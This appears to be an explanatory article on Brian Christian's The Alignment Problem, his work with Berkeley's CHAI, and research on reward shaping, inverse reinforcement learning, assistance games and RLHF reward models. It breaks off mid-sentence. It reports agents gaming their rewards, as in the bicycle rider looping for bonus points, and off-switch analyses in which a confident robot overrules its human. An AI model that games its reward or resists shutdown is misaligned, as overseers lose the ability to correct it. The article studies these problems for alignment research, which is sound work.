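# Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem and his work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI

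## Brian Christian, CHAI and the making of the book

*The Alignment Problem: Machine Learning and Human Values* is a book for general readers by the American writer Brian Christian. W. W. Norton published it in October 2020. It is about machine learning, the branch of computing in which systems learn their behaviour from examples or by trial and error instead of having programmers write it out line by line. Such a system can end up pursuing something its makers never intended. Christian (2020) uses researchers' name for the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people actually want and not a faulty stand-in for it, which they call the alignment problem.

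In *#92*, a podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian credits Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, with coining the name "the alignment problem" in 2014. Russell borrowed the word "alignment" from economists, who in the 1980s were writing about how to align the incentives of the two parties to a contract.

Russell also leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research center at Berkeley. Many of the people in the book work there or have worked with it, and Christian has worked with it too.

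### Christian's career

Christian earned a degree in computer science and philosophy at Brown University and then a master's in poetry at the University of Washington. In 2009 he was one of the hidden humans in a contest based on the Turing test, in which judges chat by keyboard and try to tell people from programs. That experience led to his first book, *The Most Human Human* (2011). His second, *Algorithms to Live By* (2016), written with the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, applies ideas from computer science to everyday decisions. He described these books and *The Alignment Problem* to Wiblin and Harris as one inquiry into what computing teaches about being human, moving from communication to decision making to values.

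His academic posts run alongside the books. Christian, in *Research*, a page of his own website, gives these dates:

| Years | Institution | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Computational Cognitive Science Lab, Berkeley | Research assistant |
| 2012–2015 | Institute of Cognitive and Brain Sciences, Berkeley | Visiting scholar |
| 2018–2019 | CITRIS, a technology research center at Berkeley | Visiting scholar |
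| 2020 | Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, Berkeley | Visiting scholar |
| 2020–present | CHAI, Berkeley | Affiliate |
| 2023–2025 | AI Policy and Governance Working Group, Institute for Advanced Study | Member |
| 2023–2026 | Human Information Processing Lab, Oxford | Doctoral researcher |
| 2026–present | CHAI, Berkeley | Research fellow |

None of Christian's "visiting scholar" posts was at CHAI, though it is easy to assume one was. The dates are also slightly uncertain, because CITRIS's *Brian Christian on the Challenges of Integrating Human Values into AI Systems*, an interview from around the book's publication, still introduces him as a visiting scholar at its Policy Lab.

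Christian was probably involved with CHAI well before his formal affiliation, which his own list dates from 2020. The center announced the book on 10 October that year, and CHAI's *Brian Christian Publishes The Alignment Problem* (2020) already calls him a "longstanding CHAI participant". Griffiths seems to have been his connection to the center. According to CHAI's *Our People*, Griffiths used to direct both the lab where Christian was an assistant in 2007 and the institute that hosted him from 2012, and he was on CHAI's founding team.

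Christian became a student again at 39. In an interview for Oxford's alumni pages, *Brian Christian* (Wood, 2024), he said the book had left him with a "sense of unfinished business". The questions he had started exploring as a journalist had become research questions. He worked under the neuroscientist Chris Summerfield, with Jakob Foerster of the engineering department as co-supervisor, and finished in 2026 with a thesis titled *What Humans Want: Models of Preference, Choice, and Reward in Minds and Machines*. He conducted his experiments on reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers, during this later period.

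### The center

Russell, already well known as co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, launched CHAI in August 2016. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) records the grant that made the center possible, $5,555,550 over five years. CHAI's *About* explains the reasoning behind the center. AI research aims at machines that are good at achieving objectives. If such machines become more capable than people, they will find solutions that people cannot predict, and some of those solutions could do irreversible harm. CHAI therefore wants to shift the field's focus from the ability to achieve arbitrary objectives to "provably beneficial systems". What counts as beneficial depends on facts about human beings, so the work needs social scientists as well as engineers.

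Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described the plan more simply as training machines to understand what a person really wants, instead of relying only on their initial programming. The research topics in the grant write-up included the structure of human value systems and what human inconsistency implies for them, which is close to what Christian later studied at Oxford. In 2016, Open Philanthropy saw only a 50% chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field.

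By the time the book came out, CHAI could name sixteen of its researchers whose work is in it: Pieter Abbeel, Andrew Critch, Anca Dragan, Daniel Filan, Jaime Fernández Fisac, Vael Gates, Alison Gopnik, Tom Griffiths, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dan Hendrycks, Michael Littman, Smitha Milli, Stuart Russell, Satinder Singh, Jacob Steinhardt and Alex Turner. That is a lot of people from one center, though CHAI counts generously. One of Littman's appearances, for instance, is for a simulation he ran with Dave Ackley in the early 1990s, more than two decades before the center existed.

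CHAI also hosted the book's launch. Its *Watch the Book Launch of The Alignment Problem* (2020) describes an online event on 21 October at which Russell gave an introduction and the journalist Nora Young interviewed Christian. Christian returned in March 2022 to answer Berkeley students' questions about the book, as CHAI's *UC Berkeley AI Value Alignment Speaker Series* (2022) reports. His closeness to the center gave him access but probably left him with less critical distance. Russell, who calls the book "fascinating" on its official page, heads the center with which Christian is affiliated.

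### How Christian researched and arranged it

Christian started full-time work on the book in the summer and fall of 2016, just as CHAI was opening. Two books had set the tone of public discussion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned in *Superintelligence* that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* was about the harm that statistical models were already doing. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that he thought of both authors as pulling a fire alarm, each in a different community. He wanted to write about how people respond to the alarm, and to teach readers enough machine learning to judge those responses.

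He also had a hunch that the two communities were working on the same problem. A six-parameter model that makes parole recommendations and a language model with 100 billion parameters both have to do what people want. By his estimate, about half the people he told about this idea at the time disagreed. Dario Amodei, lead author of the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was an early supporter. The field then changed quickly. In 2016, people who said they worked on safety got puzzled looks at NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference. A year later, the conference had a full-day workshop on the subject.

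The book tells its history through the personal stories of about a hundred researchers. Christian travelled repeatedly to Oxford for interviews and found in archives that Walter Pitts was a homeless teenager when he and the neurologist Warren McCulloch worked out the idea of a neural network in the early 1940s. Such stories show well how someone came to an idea, but they are less useful for finding out whether it works, since the person telling the story is usually the one who had the idea.

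Hamilton (2024) reports in *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian* that Christian hoped to give "a kind of machine-learning 101" to people whose training never covered the subject, such as a judge who suddenly has to use risk scores or a doctor faced with a new diagnostic model.

The nine chapters, whose titles the bookseller Fishpond lists, fall into three parts:

- **Prophecy** (Representation, Fairness, Transparency) is mostly about systems that classify and predict. Its best-known case is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, which the news organisation ProPublica investigated in 2016.
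- **Agency** (Reinforcement, Shaping, Curiosity) turns to systems that act, and to what psychologists and neuroscientists know about reward.
- **Normativity** (Imitation, Inference, Uncertainty) asks how a machine could learn from people what it ought to do, and what it should do when it isn't sure.

### Reward, and a bicycle that went in circles

The second part of the book explains reinforcement learning, which the third part builds on. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent starts in some state, such as a position on a chessboard, takes an action, lands in a new state and receives a number. The rule that gives out these numbers is the reward function, and the agent is trained to make their total as large as possible. The result is a policy, a rule for which action to take in each state.

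In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Christian contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning, where the trainer corrects every answer as it comes. An agent in a maze gets no such corrections, and its own moves determine what it sees next. It may wander for a long time before it receives any reward, and then it must work out which moves led to it. The designer also has the difficult task of finding a reward function under which exactly the intended behaviour earns the most reward.

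Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to stay upright and reach a goal at the same time. If the only reward had been at the goal, the agent would have had to get there by luck before it could learn anything about where to go. So they added some reward for driving towards the goal, but no penalty for driving away from it. The agent rode in circles, earning reward on the half of each lap that took it closer and losing none on the other half. In Christian's telling, the researchers come back from a long weekend to find the program circling as fast as it can. The passage Klassen (2016) quotes from the original paper in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describes the behaviour more plainly, as circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

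Researchers call this practice of adding extra rewards as guidance "reward shaping". Klassen simplifies the bicycle example to four squares in a row with the goal at the end. Each step loses the agent 1 point, except the step into the goal, which earns 100. If the agent also gets a bonus of 3 points for each step forward between squares, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. Going forward and back therefore returns the agent to the same square with one more point. It can repeat this forever, and however large the reward at the goal, it always scores higher by going back and forth once more before finishing.

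Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. (This is the same Russell, seventeen years before CHAI.) The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′ the agent then receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the agent marks down a reward for each step it has to wait. Take γ = 1, so that waiting costs nothing. The bonus is then simply the change in potential, and on a loop from A to B to C and back to A the bonuses add up to

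[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Each potential is added once and subtracted once. In the same way, a cyclist who returns home has descended exactly as far as they climbed, whatever the route.

In the four-square example, Klassen sets the potentials of the squares at 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal's potential is also 9. A step forward is still worth +2, but a step back is now worth −4, so a lap loses 2 points, as it did before any bonus was added. Every route from the first square to the goal gains the same 9 bonus points in total, however long it is, so the bonus doesn't change which route is best.

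The general proof is short. Let Q(s, a) be the most the agent can expect to collect if it takes action a in state s and does the best thing from then on. By definition this is the average of the immediate reward R plus γ times the best Q available in the next state:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

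This is the same equation, with R plus the bonus as the reward and Q − Φ in place of Q. The bonus therefore only lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s). Because it lowers them all equally, the best action stays the best. (With γ = 1, the values drop by exactly Φ(s) only if the goal has a potential of zero; otherwise they all also shift by one constant.) Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the whole reward function, any other kind of change can make a bad policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

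Christian summarizes the result as a rule that one should reward states of the environment, not actions of the agent. He illustrates it with Griffiths's small daughter, who was praised for sweeping some rubbish into the bin and promptly tipped it back onto the floor to sweep it up again. Christian says her father should have praised the clean floor. This summary is looser than the theorem. If the designer gave the agent a square's full potential as a reward each time it arrived there, the agent could shuttle between the third and fourth squares, gaining 6 + 9 points in bonuses and losing 2 for the steps, a net gain of 13 per lap. The daughter could likewise keep earning praise for a clean floor by making new messes, unless she lost as much for making each mess as she gained for clearing it up. The reward has to depend on the *change* in state, in both directions. Christian makes this point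 in the same interview when he adds that the designer must subtract points for moving away from the goal.

This kind of shaping is still common. But the theorem covers only which policy is best, not how soon the agent will find it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the practical benefit depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the rewards it gets from the task itself. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, which is more or less what the agent is trying to learn.

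The theorem's more important limitation for Christian's subject is that it only preserves the goal set by the original reward function. That is enough for a bicycle with a destination, but if the designer specified the wrong goal, a safe bonus will help the agent reach it faster. Russell has since come to argue that people should not write reward functions by hand, because they cannot foresee the loopholes, and Christian told Wiblin and Harris that this seems generally right to him. Russell and his colleagues have worked on alternatives in which the machine learns the reward function, either by inferring it from what people do (inverse reinforcement learning) or by helping a person while still unsure what that person wants (assistance games).

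## Inferring what people want from what they do

Christian introduces this subject with an example about toddlers. He told Wiblin and Harris that a child of about 18 months who sees an adult reaching for a clothes peg will often pick it up and hand it over, even though the child is years away from understanding that other people can hold different beliefs. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an attempt to give machines a similar ability. It reverses reinforcement learning by starting with the behaviour and searching for the reward function.

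### Many goals fit the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions fit a given policy. A reward function fits if the observed policy earns at least as much under it as any alternative would. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives their condition for an expert who takes action 1 in every state (one can always number the actions so that this is true):

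(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a

R lists the reward of each state, γ is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix. P₁ and Pₐ give the chances of moving from one state to another under the expert's action and under an alternative action a. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value V of each state, which is the discounted reward the expert can expect from there on. The condition therefore amounts to P₁V ≥ PₐV, which means that in every state, the expert's action leads on average to a state at least as good as any other action would.

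If R is zero everywhere, then V is zero too, so both sides are equal and the condition holds whatever the expert did. This is because someone who wants nothing has no reason to prefer one action over another, so any behavior is consistent with a reward of zero.

Even after ruling out the zero reward, many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A person who walks to the end of a four-square corridor and stays there may value only the last square, or may value each square a little more than the one before. Both explanations fit the walk equally well. But if someone blocks off the last square, the person has no reason to set out under the first explanation, while under the second they would still walk to the third square. The theorem on reward shaping adds endless further candidates, because adding a potential-based bonus doesn't change the behaviour of someone who follows the best policy.

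Ng and Russell preferred reward functions that make the expert's action beat the next best one by a wide margin, and that keep rewards small and confined to few states. These tie-breakers are sensible, but they aren't guaranteed to pick the true reward. More varied evidence helps more than tie-breakers do. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show, for a class of problems in which the agent's choices are somewhat random, that watching the same agent under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Blocking the corridor is a small example of changing the environment.

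### Learning to drive, well or badly

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to make good use of IRL without resolving the ambiguity. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … = w·φ(s)

In their driving simulator, the features recorded which lane the car was in, counting the verge on each side as a lane, and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. The total reward of a policy is w·μ, where w is the vector of feature weights and μ records how much of each feature the policy accumulates over time. If the learner's μ is within a distance ε of the expert's, their total rewards differ by at most ε for any w of length 1 or less. The learner can therefore do nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own weights without knowing them.

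The algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until the margin is negligible.

One of the researchers drove in the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them atrocious. The car always went faster than the rest of the traffic, so avoiding a collision sometimes meant leaving the road. The results for collisions were:

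| Style | Demonstrator's time in collision | Learner's time in collision | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right verge, returning to the road to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring all cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

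The demonstrators in the last two rows crashed equally often, one on purpose and the other through indifference. Among the features Abbeel and Ng report, collisions got one of the largest positive weights for the first demonstrator but almost no weight for the second, whose weight for the middle lane was 0.813. Counting crashes alone would have missed this difference. Still, Abbeel and Ng say only that the weights "generally make intuitive sense", and their theory guarantees nothing about them.

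Christian uses this experiment to explain why inferring goals is useful. Copying a driver requires an example for every pattern of traffic, but the driver has only a few goals: don't hit anything, keep moving, stay to the right. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that "often our goals are simpler than our actions". By the late 2000s, a group at Stanford was using the same approach to teach a real helicopter to perform stunts from a human pilot's attempts. According to Christian, even when the pilot botched a stunt, the system could infer what the pilot was trying to do and then fly it better.

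But a helicopter's state can be described with only a couple of dozen numbers, such as its orientation and speed, and the engineers knew which ones mattered. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies only to doing a task about as well as the expert in the setting where the expert demonstrated it. An AI system that is supposed to act on people's values in new situations needs to infer the reward itself correctly, but different rewards can explain the same behavior.

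### Two players and one reward

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out two other problems with using plain IRL for alignment. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning and adopts their reward function will want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the *person's* reward. Second, IRL assumes the person is performing the task as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were watching. This is often a poor way to teach, because a good teacher would explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is.

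Their model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, each player's action and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. Both players do better when the human teaches and the robot learns, so neither behavior has to be programmed in.

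One of the paper's examples shows why. A human and a robot make office supplies, with a paperclip worth θ and a staple worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. A human working as if alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot with no prior leaning would conclude that θ is between 0.5 and 1 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that the preference is about even and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This lowers the value of the human's own items by 0.04 but raises the combined total by more than 3. By the same arithmetic, making one of each is better whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

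*Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and others, applies this thinking to a reward function that a designer has written. The robot should treat the function as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell gives an example in the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018). A designer sets rewards for a robot that will cross grass and gravel to fetch gold. Later the robot comes to some other terrain, say a marsh. A designer who hates marshes and one who doesn't mind them would have written the same rewards, because neither was thinking of marshes. The rewards are therefore no evidence of how the designer feels about marshes, even if the program assigns marshes a number, and the robot has reason to go around or ask. Christian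 expected future systems to include something like this.

### The off switch

The best-known result from this line of work concerns a robot that could stop people from turning it off. An ordinary reinforcement learner has a reason to do so, since it gets no more reward once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked what changes if the robot is working for a human's benefit but is unsure what would benefit the human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

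Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which it is, but the robot doesn't.

- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Deferring to a human who never errs yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm.

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But the human's decision has to depend on what the action is worth. If the human allowed the action at random with probability q, deferring would yield 2q, which is never more than the robot gets by acting.

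Now let the human make the wrong choice at rate e. Deferring yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

which falls below 2 once e is above 0.4. That threshold is exactly the robot's own chance of being wrong, and this is no coincidence. If the robot believes with probability p (at least one half) that the action is good, acting yields 20p − 10 and deferring yields 10p − 10e. Deferring is better only while e is less than 1 − p. A robot that is 99% sure will therefore overrule anyone who errs more than one time in a hundred.

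Sometimes a machine should ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child shut it down. Christian's example is a driver who knocks the autopilot's off button with an elbow while reaching for a drink. But as a robot learns more about a person, it becomes more confident about what they want and has less reason to defer, as Hadfield-Menell told the Future of Life Institute. In later work with Milli, he found that a robot that starts out assuming people care about fewer things than they do becomes overconfident and disobeys too often. Since designers are bound to leave something out, he takes this as an argument for making machines more obedient than the theory recommends.

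*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the human first communicates their preferences and the robot estimates the rest. When the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the off switch alone only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee this. The off-switch result is best read as a design condition. It explains why a machine should be unsure of its goal, but it can't ensure that the machine is unsure about the right things.

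### People who act against their own wishes

All of these methods need some assumption about how behaviour relates to wants, and people don't reliably do what is good for them. Social media apps record how many milliseconds an image stays on the screen, and Christian knows someone with an alcohol addiction whose feed detected that they stare at pictures of alcohol. An algorithm that treats looking at something as wanting it will keep showing them those pictures. The same person might pour away every bottle in the house to avoid temptation, and Christian told Wiblin and Harris that there were not yet any good formal models of people who try to control their own later choices. As one remedy, he suggests letting people inspect and correct the values a system has attributed to them.

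Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that the problem is more basic. An observer sees only what someone does, which depends on both what they want and how they go about getting it. In the off-switch game, a human who wants the action and errs 10% of the time presses the switch in 10% of cases, and so does a human who doesn't want the action and errs 90% of the time. Watching them for longer won't show which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that choosing the simplest explanation isn't a reliable solution, because absurd explanations, such as a person who wants the opposite of everything they pursue and fails every time, can be about as simple as sensible ones.

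The usual reply to the impossibility argument is that people infer each other's wishes every day by assuming that others are roughly competent and err in familiar ways, so machines could start from the same assumptions. AI researchers would then need to borrow from psychology, as Christian expected. This reply seems right, and it means that the impossibility argument doesn't rule out learning values in practice, but somebody still has to get the assumptions right. In *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider it practically impossible to capture the true relation between preferences and behaviour in a simple model. Hadfield-Menell advises erring on the side of underestimating how rational people are. The machine then learns less from each choice, but it is less likely to treat a person's mistake as something they wanted.

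Another question is whose wishes count. Christian remarked in 2021 that one human with one robot poorly represents a model that people rent from a company. Hadfield-Menell had raised much the same issue in 2018. He argued that when a system has a designer and a user, more control for one means less for the other, and that a system that responds to everybody is easy to abuse. His example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users of the forum 4chan deliberately radicalised. Assistance games can include more players, but the mathematics doesn't determine how to weigh them against each other.

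### Do assistance games scale?

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with fewer than twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a Berkeley paper co-written by Russell and Dragan, studies a much larger one in the building game Minecraft. A human builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose one for each mistake.

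A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did badly. Early in training most of its guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. One neural network predicts the plan and the human's next moves, and a search procedure like the one in the Go program AlphaZero uses these predictions to choose what to do. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the result with two assistants trained by imitation, using a simulated human:

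| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the human will do next | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for an expert human. They especially liked how AssistanceZero handled corrections. After a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove the others itself.

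The experiment also bears on the problem of irrationality. Simulated humans that only maximised reward predicted real players' moves badly and built far too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes when people managed 25%. The best model combined planning with imitation of recorded players and reached 26%. Laidlaw and colleagues could build it because they had given the players their building plans, and so knew what each of them wanted. This avoids the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, but only for goals that an experimenter can assign, because nobody can record people pursuing their deeper values while already knowing what those values are.

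The study also did not include a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind most chatbots, because it is hard to judge a single move in Minecraft on its own. The results show that the assistance game beats imitation but leave open whether it beats RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch how one might train a language model using an assistance game.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) have since applied the idea to language models, without training one, in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their program, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might mean and simulate how the user would answer a question. It then asks the question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's trouble. This applies the reasoning of the off-switch game to everyday requests. On a test of household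 planning, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct it afterwards, it often went ahead without asking. This is early evidence, because a language model simulated the users and REVOIR looks only about one exchange ahead.

Better engineering can't remove every limit, either. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), another Berkeley paper with Russell, studies a game that the two players play repeatedly, in which what the human wants can change from round to round. It gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee: over time, the pair's average reward is at least about 63% of what the best pair of fixed strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method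 can guarantee a higher share in every such game, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Particular games may be much easier. A bigger concern in practice is that the guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed learning algorithm too.

Some researchers prefer not to guess goals at all. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that writes only text a language model can predict with high confidence, then stops. It writes the boilerplate and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. Because the assistant doesn't estimate the programmer's goal, it can't get that goal wrong, but it also has no estimate to revise when the programmer corrects it.

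## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can at least attempt the task. Most people can't do a backflip, steer a robot's joints through one, or write down the forces involved, but they can recognize one when they see it. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that a 2017 paper on this kind of task was a "key link" between the helicopter experiments and modern alignment research.

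In that paper, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people only to compare. (The lead author, Paul Christiano, is easily confused with Brian Christian.) Their method runs three processes side by side:

- An agent acts in a simulated world, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to collect as much *predicted* reward as it can.
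- The program shows a person two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better one, calls them equal or says they can't be compared.
- A neural network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit all the choices made so far.

At first the robot wriggles at random, and the person picks whichever wriggle looks slightly more like the start of a flip. Christian writes that after about 900 choices, made over about an hour, the robot was doing backflips and landing them. That time is consistent with the paper's other experiments, in which contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison. Christian also writes that Christiano and Leike had not expected this to work.

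### From choices to numbers

The reward model has to turn "this one" into a number. It does so by treating each choice as more or less likely depending on the rewards of the two clips:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A is the predicted reward added up over clip A. If r_A is 2 and r_B is 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a predicted chance of about 73% that the person chooses A. If r_A is 4 instead, the chance is 95%. Training then adjusts the predicted rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. In the 73% case, a choice of A raises r_A a little, while a choice of B lowers it by almost three times as much because B was less likely.

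The formula comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. Chess ratings work in much the same way, in that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so comparisons can't show whether either clip is any good. Someone who likes both clips and someone who dislikes both may make the same choices. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero. That does no harm when the agent only has to choose the best available flip, but it would matter to a machine deciding whether to act at all, like the robot in the off-switch game.

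The formula also implies that people make mistakes mainly when the options are close in reward. But people sometimes press the wrong button by accident. With a reward gap of 10, the formula gives such a slip a chance of about 1 in 22,000, so a single one would badly distort the learned rewards. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the chance of a wrong choice at 5% or more. This handles random slips but not errors that most people share, which the model will learn as preferences.

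Christiano and colleagues tested the method on standard tasks in simulated robotics and Atari games. It worked on most of them with between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback. On some tasks the agent did better than one trained on the true reward. They suggest this may be because people reward progress along the way, which amounts to good reward shaping. People had to keep comparing clips while the agent learned, because otherwise it could exploit weaknesses in the reward model, much as the bicycle agent exploited its bonus.

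Learning a reward from human comparisons is an assistance game in which the human may only state preferences. It is also limited by what the reward model can represent. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a simulated hopping robot that learned from 300 comparisons to do two backflips in one jump. The robot failed to learn this with a reward model that scored each moment separately, because no single moment shows how many times the robot has already flipped.

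### From backflips to chatbots

In 2021 Christian found the backflip result very encouraging but doubted that it would be simple to scale up. He imagined showing someone two simulated front pages of the *New York Times* from 2030 and asking which portrays a happier world. Wiblin suspected that teaching even helpfulness might take impossibly many examples.

After the book appeared, developers made the method, now known as RLHF, a standard part of training chatbots. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Crowdworkers choose between two answers to the same request, following the developer's guidelines on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. A reward model learns from these choices to give any answer a single score. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well.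 Some newer methods skip the separate reward model but learn equivalent preferences from the same data.

Wiblin's worry about quantity was too pessimistic. Public collections of tens of thousands to several hundred thousand comparisons are enough to train a usable reward model. Christian's own doubt has held up better. RLHF has mostly avoided his front-page question rather than answering it, because crowdworkers judge two answers to one request, which is far easier than judging two futures.

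A chatbot's reward model can learn from so few comparisons partly because it starts as a copy of a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Developers alter the copy to produce a score instead of the next word. Christian described the backflip program, by contrast, as beginning with a "blank slate" about what the human wanted. His experiments at Oxford show that a reward model inherits more than knowledge from the language model.

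### Scoring every possible word

Reward models are usually discarded once the chatbot is trained, and few researchers had studied which answers they score highly. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues tested ten open reward models from RewardBench, a public ranking. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3. The researchers had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the units of text that language models process, such as whole words, fragments of words, emoji and bits of computer code. Gemma has about 256,000 of them and Llama 3 about 128,000, few enough to test them all.

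This avoids a problem with simply asking a chatbot. When the researchers looked at chatbots' most probable first words, they mostly found common openings such as "The" and "A".

Two models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but the small Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Across all ten models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens.

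More worryingly, the Gemma-based model ranked "blacks" near the bottom of its list, among words for murder and rape. Christian and colleagues found that reward models systematically undervalue references to groups such as Jews, Black people and gay people. They suspect this is a side effect of training against harmful answers. If crowdworkers keep rejecting offensive answers that mention a group, a reward model may learn to penalize the mention itself.

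The wording of the question also affected the scores. When asked for the greatest thing, the models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, and when asked for the worst thing, they did the reverse. They also overvalued common words. A reward model's score therefore reflects more than how much people would like the answer.

### Love, freedom and the base model

The contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" comes from only one question and two models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested it more thoroughly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst, and used word lists that psychologists had validated. One list divides 263 words into agency (achieving one's own goals, as in "success" and "skills") and communion (forming and keeping relationships,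 as in "love" and "friends").

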